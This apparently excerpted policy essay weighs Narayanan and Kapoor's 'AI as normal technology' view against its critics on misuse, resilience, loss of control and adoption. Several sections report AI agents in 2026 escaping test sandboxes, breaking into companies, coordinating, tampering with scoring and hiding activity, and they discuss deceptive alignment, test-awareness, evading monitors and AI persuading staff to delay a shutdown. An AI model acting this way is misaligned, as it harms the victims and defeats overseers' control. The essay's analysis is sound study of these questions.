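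The speed of progress makes it harder to be confident that defenders will keep the advantage they had with fuzzers, but it does not undermine the policy that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. AISI itself advises installing updates, controlling access and keeping good logs, and sees a "critical window to build resilience".

### Biological weapons and the trial of novices

Making a biological weapon takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI may make the information easier to get, so they want to strengthen defences at the later steps. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. Trusted experts can also look for gaps in these defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI to get the information.

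*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks they worked, without help from other people, on tasks that represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

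Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

AI appeared more helpful on finer measures, with the AI group doing better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI hindering beginners somewhat, making no difference or helping them quite a lot. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial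 had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

The main result supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since models that outperform experts on written biology tests gave beginners little measurable help in completing the laboratory work. The trial also left out two barriers they emphasise, because participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both and combine the separate tasks into one process.

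The detailed results are less reassuring about whether practical skill is a barrier. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, but 55 per cent of participants managed it with the internet alone and 69 per cent managed it with AI, the largest gain on any core task. AI was less helpful for assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Newer or more specialised models may make fewer of these factual errors. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for today's best models.

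Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, because dangerous information is already available online. Their argument is useful for deciding where to put defences, but it is a poor guide to the size of the danger. If AI made each attempt 40 per cent more likely to succeed and the number of attempts stayed the same, the expected number of successful attacks would also rise by 40 per cent.

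According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several AI companies recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The trial can't rule this out either, so under the companies' more cautious standard the restrictions should stay. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger evidence of harm than the trial provides before governments impose restrictions.

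### Strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor call their preferred policy resilience, which is a society's capacity to absorb harm, recover from it and adapt, wherever the harm starts. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm beforehand, which is difficult with AI because so many of its risks become clear only in use. Liability works afterwards, if victims can prove what caused their harm. Resilience means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four categories:

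- Broad resilience protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of every kind.
- Preparatory measures make good policy and technical defences possible. They include research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency from developers and international cooperation.
- Defences that help whatever AI becomes include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for software makers to use AI defensively.
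- Measures that disperse power include open models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that even people who expect superintelligence will support everything here except the measures that disperse power.

Resilience relies on several layers of defence, so that no single failure is decisive. If an attack must pass four independent layers, and each stops half the attempts that reach it, 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, of attacks succeed. If one layer fails completely, the figure rises to 12.5 per cent, which is bad but not disastrous.

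However, AI could weaken all the layers at once. If it raised an attacker's chance of passing each of the four layers from 50 to 70 per cent, about 24 per cent of attacks (0.7⁴) would succeed, nearly four times as many as before. Layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. Adding a control on laboratory materials to an email filter and a secure browser would help more than adding a third piece of software, because a model that is good at deceiving software can't produce the materials.

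### Restricting access

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by restricting chip exports, requiring licences to build or distribute models, or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why this appeals to people who fear superintelligence, since a government could watch a handful of developers closely. But they think enforcement would fail. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more data centres, and criminals could ignore the licensing rules. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, governments would also have to restrict both open-weight models and online access to capable closed models.

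A policy that depends on keeping models secret can fail in a single day if somebody leaks or steals a model's weights, or if a new method makes training much cheaper. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a discussion of cyber risk worried that many leading AI companies protect their models about as well as a university or a start-up would. If the chance of a serious leak were 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 65 per cent. A leak would do more damage if governments had relied on secrecy and neglected other defences.

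Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions would have drawbacks even if they worked. More products would rely on the same model and be exposed to its flaws. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety research requires. And if developers made their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while a determined state could train its own model for the task.

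The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that nonproliferation makes societies less resilient. Alexander and his colleagues ask whether a government could more easily cut off terrorists' money in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also deny wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. They expect those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and they favour company regulation and international treaties, which they think would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI.

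The bank example illustrates one part of resilience, which is that a government can respond faster when it needs to instruct only a few firms. Anthropic's quick action against the espionage group also suggests this. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what happens when one of those few firms fails. A country with only three banks can enforce sanctions easily, but the collapse of one would do it serious harm. Whether it is better to have few firms depends on whether the threat comes from outside them or from a fault within them.

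### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never says exactly what "extraordinary" government action would involve, so they offer three marks of their own:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect and not because of harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary still when a less restrictive measure would address the same risk.
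- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal could misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat these three marks as a scale, so the more of them an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. They place voluntary testing of models before release low on the scale, and think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention. Licences for models and restrictions on open weights come much higher, and they ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

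By these criteria, some of their own proposals look fairly extraordinary. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, for example, would act before any attack and burden companies that had done nothing wrong. The most important difference between that law and a ban on open-weight models is how much each would burden honest users. Screening would delay some orders, whereas a ban would deprive everyone of the models. Weighing a measure's benefits against its burdens seems more useful than counting how many criteria it meets.

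Kapoor and Narayanan draw on four earlier cases, including nuclear nonproliferation, which partly succeeded but took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments had scarce uranium to control, and they could build the system once and then maintain it, whereas AI will not be the last digital technology useful to criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on AI would permanently expand government power over what people may build and publish.

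For people who favour strengthening defences over restricting AI, encryption is the best example of a technology that it would have been a mistake to restrict. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so it controlled exports of encryption software, proposed that the software include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

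Encryption is an imperfect comparison, because it mainly protects its users. A model that can break into a network is useful for defence, but it can also do direct harm. Bomb-making instructions are a closer comparison. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban whose first draft covered any such instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against people who knowingly help a crime by giving instructions. That law depends on intent, so it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that answers millions of people. An interactive assistant can also correct a beginner's mistakes, which a page of instructions can't do.

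Dynamite is a counterexample, because Americans accepted much more surveillance by the Federal Bureau of Investigation after terrorists began to use dynamite widely. The four cases show that governments sometimes overreact to a dangerous technology and sometimes restrict it for good reasons. They do not show whether restrictions on AI would be justified, which depends on how much harm the models can do and how well other defences work.

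### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if nonproliferation can delay attackers by only a few months, governments should put most of their effort into resilience. Some critics agree that the delay would be short but think it would be very valuable.

Helen Toner takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands is unrealistic and tends towards authoritarianism. She wants societies to make the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, when defenders can prepare for what they know is coming.

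Mythos Preview is the best example so far. According to Lawfare, companies responsible for important software, including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, and may have needed only a few weeks. In the earlier example, a hospital was exposed for 15 weeks when its software maker had an eight-week head start. With a head start of 17 weeks, about four months, it would be exposed for six. But an organisation that takes a year to install updates would still be exposed for more than eight months.

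Lawfare also points out that defences against biological threats are much harder to strengthen. Developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and building sturdier infrastructure take far longer than fixing software, so a buffer of a few months would achieve little unless the work had started years earlier. A mistaken release of open weights would also be irreversible. The case for delaying a release is therefore strongest when a model adds a dangerous biological capability, even though the evidence of harm is currently stronger for cyber attacks.

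Restricting access to a model delays its benefits, and whoever chooses the first users decides which defenders get help. Large software companies are obvious candidates, but a rural hospital may have to wait. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan consider schemes that give selected defenders early access, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

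The two sides therefore disagree about less than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Both can support temporarily limiting who uses a new model, provided that defenders use the time to strengthen defences. They still disagree about permanent limits and about whether governments should be able to impose them without specific evidence of harm.

### Whether governments can build resilience

Resilience requires much more from governments than a ban does. A legislature has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to warn thousands of local organisations quickly and help them respond. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers,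 although some members of Congress had written a letter asking for better coordination on cyber risks.

Restricting AI companies is politically easier than strengthening defences, because a president could impose restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such measures are morally satisfying because they mostly burden the companies that create the risk. They still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, since a government that learned to make policy well would be better prepared for other technologies too.

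This admission weakens the comparison of the two policies. Well-funded resilience may be better than leaky nonproliferation, but the real alternative could be underfunded resilience. Timing is also a problem, because AISI estimates progress in months, while hospitals budget by the year and a new law can take several years. A restriction that gains four months is more attractive to a government that is slow to do anything else, but a government that wastes those months gets almost no benefit from the restriction.

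In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND Corporation paper, Jackson (2026) argues that governments and firms have a self-interested reason to act. When AI incidents are frequent, he argues, the winner is whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting losses from accidents, attacks and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 5 to incidents. A second country starts two years later, gains 8 a year and loses 2. The first country's net gain is 5 a year and the second's is 6, so the second overtakes the first 12 years after the first started.

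That incentive is strongest when a country or firm would suffer the harm itself, and weaker when the benefits of good defence go to others. A small business that secures its computers also prevents criminals from using them to attack someone else, but nobody pays it for this, so it will probably spend too little on security. Public money could make up the difference. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments do not invest early, they will later feel forced to take more burdensome and less effective measures. A major attack on unprepared hospitals would probably hasten this, because politicians could restrict AI companies within days, while stronger defences would take years to build.

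## Why loss of control is ranked low

An AI system might also cause a catastrophe that nobody intended by escaping the control of the people who run it. Narayanan and Kapoor rank this risk well below accidents and misuse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss, and they expect the defences that stop criminals to work against a misaligned system too. Their main argument is that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, and that people can decide how much power it gets.

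### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the link between an AI system's capability and its power. If a company uses an AI system to pay its suppliers, the system's capability is how well it handles invoices. Its power is what it can change in the world, which depends on whether it can only draft payments for an accountant to send, can send up to $1,000 by itself, or can empty the account. A better model handles invoices better, but it doesn't raise the $1,000 limit the company set. People who fear superintelligence would instead try to build a system that would not misuse the account even if it had full access.

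Narayanan and Kapoor support the distinction by comparing modern people with their distant ancestors. Human biology has hardly changed, yet modern people can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool that adds to human power.

The comparison shows that power comes largely from tools, but earlier tools did not use other tools, as AI agents do. The payments example also assumes that the system has only the powers the company gave it. A system that can find flaws in software might get round the $1,000 limit, because the ability to break into computers directly gives it power. Capability and power are therefore hardest to separate in cyber security, where the AI Security Institute's tests have shown very fast progress.

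### Whether AI can outgrow the people who use it

AI systems would be much harder to control if they could outwit their overseers at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use it. They accept chess as an exception, because a chess program calculates so fast that a human partner can hardly improve on its moves. But few real tasks depend on such speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automated tool for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the whole system.

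"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chance limits performance in many other tasks. For example, a scandal that nobody could have foreseen may decide an election. Some error remains however well a forecaster uses the available information. The paper calls this error "irreducible" and suggests that skilled people are already close to that minimum in some important fields.

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project see no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The most talented person in a city of a million will usually beat the most talented person in a village of 100, and better methods raise the standard further. They suggest that an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", who beat the previous best, and forecasting websites then found better ways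 to combine many people's judgements.

They also reject the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare, citing a tongue-in-cheek paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person, even though it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can settle whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

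Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that they had never thought human ability was biologically fixed. Better polls and training make forecasters more accurate, and AI may help them too. They claim that enormous amounts of calculation don't help in forecasting as they do in chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can achieve nearly all the accuracy possible.

This answers the point about biology but makes their general claim hard to disprove. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it, AI can never surpass them. It is more useful to ask whether the person still adds anything. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person with a chess computer could beat a computer playing alone. Then the programs became so strong that the person no longer helped. If the same happened in network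 security, a human overseer would be approving decisions they could not judge.

Biologists were limited by more than speed. For years, the best methods of predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins scored about 40 out of 100 in an international competition. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 90 in 2020, so researchers had been nowhere near an irreducible limit. This is a good counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability. But AlphaFold also illustrates their distinction between capability and power, because it has almost no power of its own. Biologists run it and decide what to do with its predictions.

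### The predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Based on their view of human ability, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They meant particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They gave no date for either prediction. They also admitted that the wording was imprecise, because they were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

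The best evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute that uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and lower scores are better. In October 2025 the superforecasters' combined score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, was 0.081, and the best language model's was 0.101. Models had already overtaken the median member of the public. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters equalled about a year of model progress, and in a later straight-line projection models matched the superforecasters around the middle of 2027.

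The forecasting prediction has held so far, though AI is catching up. Matching trained teams would not refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform them. Many ForecastBench questions also concern things like economic data, where models may do better than on elections. A clear and growing lead over superforecasters on political questions would show that people had not been near the limit of how accurately such questions can be forecast.

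The most relevant study on persuasion is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a study in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so the study revealed little about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. By that standard, the donations in the 2026 study do not refute their prediction either.

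The study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion because they thought human performance was close to its limit there, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly threefold lead over professionals. The prediction is also narrower than their safety argument requires. An AI system might persuade an employee to share a password or delay a shutdown, and the employee may lose nothing personally and may believe he is helping his employer. Such persuasion could weaken human control without anyone acting against their own interests. The literal prediction may never be properly tested, because it would be unethical to run an experiment that tried to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

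### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extreme ways to keep an AI system safe. A company can leave safety decisions to the model and trust its training, or it can have a person approve every action. They see a small role for each. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. Either the reviewer starts approving actions without reading them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. If software picked out the 2 per cent of actions that looked most unusual, the reviews would take 20 minutes, but the reviewer could miss harmful actions that the software didn't pick out.

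Most of the methods they rely on lie between these extremes and come from older fields such as computer security and the engineering of complex systems. The company with the payments agent could use several at once:

- Auditing means testing the agent before the company starts to use it, and again at intervals, to see whether it does what it should.
- Monitoring means watching the agent at work and calling in a person when its behaviour departs from what the company expects.
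- A fail-safe holds all payments when something breaks.
- Under least privilege, the agent can open invoices and the payments account but not the personnel files.

AI researchers have added newer methods. Developers can use one language model to judge whether another's proposed action is safe, train agents to pass uncertain decisions to a person, or have a simpler, more reliable AI system oversee a more capable but less reliable one. As with accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such methods mainly for commercial reasons, with regulation reinforcing those incentives. They wrote in the 2025 guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

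Critics at the AI Futures Project agree that control is valuable while AI is close to the human level. Even in their scenario, a mediocre control system helps buy humanity enough time to survive. But they doubt it would work against anything much more capable. To explain why, they borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but nothing protects them from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency.

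Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that defenders know who is on their side, but a spy agency can't assume either. Even with excellent computer security, the CIA has to worry that some of its employees work for Russia, so it puts great effort into checking their loyalty. Alexander and his colleagues think a hostile superintelligence would be like the opponents a spy agency faces, and that the only good strategy is to avoid creating one, which requires alignment.

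Spy agencies check their employees' loyalty and also restrict which secrets each employee can see, so the comparison supports using both methods. Control is also easier to verify. An engineer can check whether an agent has the password to a bank account, but nobody can yet reliably check what a model would do with the money. How long that advantage lasts depends on whether overseers, with the help of AI, can keep up with the systems they oversee. The two sides therefore disagree about control largely because they disagree about human ability.

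### Early tests and deception

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It takes the goal literally, acquires ever more power, and uses up the resources that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would never get that far. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well, so an over-literal system should fail early.

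Testing before deployment is a convincing answer to exaggerated versions of the danger, but a weaker one to rare failures. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The argument also assumes that organisations wait for the results. Some critics doubt this, pointing out that AI laboratories are racing and may accept errors to move faster, and that the US armed forces already use AI widely.

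Deception is a more serious difficulty. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in tests but harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. According to the British magazine Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told the New York Times that AI systems had given users answers that the systems almost certainly "knew" to be false, although neither their instructions nor the purpose of their training called for it.

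Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, though an important one, and note that developers already test powerful models for it. People who expect superintelligence consider it a time bomb, because a sufficiently capable system could pass any test and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can guard against this because they can examine a model's inner workings, because better AI makes deception easier to detect as well as easier to carry out, and because the defences outside a model remain even if it passes the tests deceptively. They concede that how well developers can examine a model depends on how they build it and how much they invest in understanding it.

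Developers can also copy a model and put it through the same situation thousands of times, which investigators can't do with a human suspect. But a test for deception is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Even if deception is an engineering problem, developers may not solve it in time.

Gradual testing has a further weakness, which became obvious in 2026: the tests themselves can be dangerous.

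### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion first and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. The following week, OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible.

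OpenAI had expected the agents to work separately. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, investigators from two outside AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had communicated, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. Some of their tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Some agents tried to interfere with the scoring or hide part of their activity. METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

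Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real companies, according to The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026). That is about one run in 47,000, but Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so the rate is a poor guide to what Claude does in ordinary use. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

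The known number of incidents kept growing. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI told dozens of outside organisations that its models might have got past their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected them. By late September OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Marcus (2026), *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, citing Axios. Most of these had caused no known harm outside the companies. A total that large must include trivial events as well as serious break-ins, so it better indicates how much the companies had failed to examine than how much damage their agents had done.

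Both companies stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the trial-and-error training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. For several weeks Anthropic suspended the riskier parts of its training and outside tests of its models' hacking skills. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on its environment during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authority.

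### Whether control failed or was missing

Security specialists mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, and expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed both views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology on 14 September.

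They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI did not use known methods of control, and that those methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But they deny that 30-year-old techniques alone can keep AI agents secure. They now describe control as an unsolved problem that needs more research, better tools and companies organised to use them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They think alignment helps but is not enough, and expect companies to achieve more by spending additional money on control than on alignment.

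Narayanan and Kapoor also list their mistakes. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they gave too little weight to how unevenly its abilities develop.

These are substantial concessions. The claim that risks arise at deployment was close to the centre of their original argument, but agents caused these incidents before anyone had deployed them in the ordinary sense. In 2025 they also wrote that control did not seem particularly hard, but a year later they called for urgent investment so that it can keep pace with capability. They are still "cautiously optimistic" that it can, given the right investment and policies.

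They thought other parts of the framework held up, in particular the expectation that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. The companies changed course within weeks. By comparison, policymakers took well over a decade to recognise the harms of social media, as Narayanan had noted in the Persuasion interview before the incidents became known.

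Several writers object to calling the agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), which counted three major escapes by 9 September, calls the word a misleading comparison with people that hides the real issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects it but maintains that the systems pose risks. The word suggests a rebellion, and the investigators found no evidence of one. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in a test, much as the boat-racing agent circled for points. Their motive matters for the remedy, since a company can set better tasks and build stronger barriers, but it matters less to the owner of a network that an agent has broken into.

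The incidents also were not loss of control in the strict sense, since OpenAI stopped its agents and no serious harm is known. Those facts are fairly strong evidence that the incidents were ordinary security failures that were caught and corrected.

But the companies were slow to catch them. The victim announced the July intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face's alarms went off, The New Indian Express notes, but they ranked the intrusion too low to matter. Anthropic found its break-ins only by looking back through old runs, some from April. The agents' poor hiding is only mildly reassuring, because any agent that hid well would be missing from the record. OpenAI's September escape happened after the company had strengthened its controls.

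The incidents show that an agent can gain power that nobody gave it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor proposed to prevent. They do not show that control is impossible, since OpenAI had not properly tried it. They count most against the idea that commercial interest will lead companies to control their AI. OpenAI and Anthropic understand the technology as well as anyone and had a great deal to lose, yet neither had taken adequate precautions. Given how loose their testing was, there is little reason to expect better from a smaller company with less expertise, unless a regulator or an insurer insists on it.

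They also give some support to alignment, because an agent with no tendency to break into other companies' systems would have been safe even behind a weak barrier. The two approaches reinforce each other. If training kept attempted break-ins to one run in 47,000 and controls stopped 99 per cent of the attempts, a million runs would produce about 0.2 break-ins, compared with 21 without the controls. The benefit would be smaller if the agents that attempt break-ins were also the best at defeating the controls, as critics at the AI Futures Project would expect of more capable systems.

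Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether the public reaction changes how companies behave, and they consider it a test of their framework. thezvi, who calls OpenAI's earlier conduct highly negligent, thinks the company has since handled incidents much more responsibly internally but still disclosed them too slowly. The pauses are another encouraging sign, but they were voluntary and expensive. They were also possible only because the models were still on the companies' own computers, so nobody could pause an open-weight model this way.

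## Uneven adoption and the harms below catastrophe

The harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to matter most can occur when AI does exactly what its owner wants, unlike the break-ins of 2026, which were failures that the AI companies would have liked to prevent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they list, among others, entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and democratic decline. These harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and AI amplifies problems societies already have.

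In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It accused the company of helping competing landlords share data and keep rents high, which RealPage denied. If the accusation was right, the software had not malfunctioned, and its customers, the landlords, had no reason to complain. Market forces discourage many accidents, but they do little to prevent harms to other people that benefit the customer.

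Narayanan and Kapoor give these harms more weight than catastrophe because the harms require no new capability or unusual motive. They describe their concern as "simply about the current path of capitalism". Their ranking depends on AI being normal technology, and it is mostly a judgement about likelihood, since one catastrophe could outweigh all of these harms combined.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public debate about a hypothetical loss of control pushes aside questions of who owns data, who holds power and who gets the profits. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published some evidence against this, from experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's present harms. The experiments did not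 test whether legislators and journalists, who have limited time, neglect one subject for the other.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the Industrial Revolution. People crowded into fast-growing cities and worked in harsh conditions, and inequality and exploitation contributed to the rise of socialism and Marxism. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up later, and industrialisation eventually made most people much richer.

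The Industrial Revolution supports the claim that a normal technology can do great harm without ending civilisation. It offers less support for Narayanan's argument that slow change gives governments time to respond, because British governments also had decades to respond, and many workers still lived and died before wages caught up.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear where they would go if machines took over that too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that nobody has yet automated, including tasks that do not exist today. Even if they are right, those tasks might pay badly.

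### Countries

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues from the industrial revolutions that a general-purpose technology matters mainly because it raises productivity across the whole economy. The largest gains therefore go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, often decades after its invention. This differs from the familiar theory that a country gains power by inventing a new industry and dominating it while the profits are high.

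Ding thinks how widely a country adopts a technology depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce many ordinary engineers who can use it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the wide spread of machine-based manufacturing in the United States, supported by broad training in mechanical engineering. Likewise, Japan's strength in electronics in the 1980s did not make it the leading economy, because the United States used computers more widely.

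Today the United States leads in developing AI but is well behind in the share of people who use it. The figures below are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The early 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026). The later figures come from Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

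| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The United States ranked 21st in both quarters. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Microsoft says this is partly because AI is harder to introduce across a large workforce than in a small, digitally centralised country such as Singapore.

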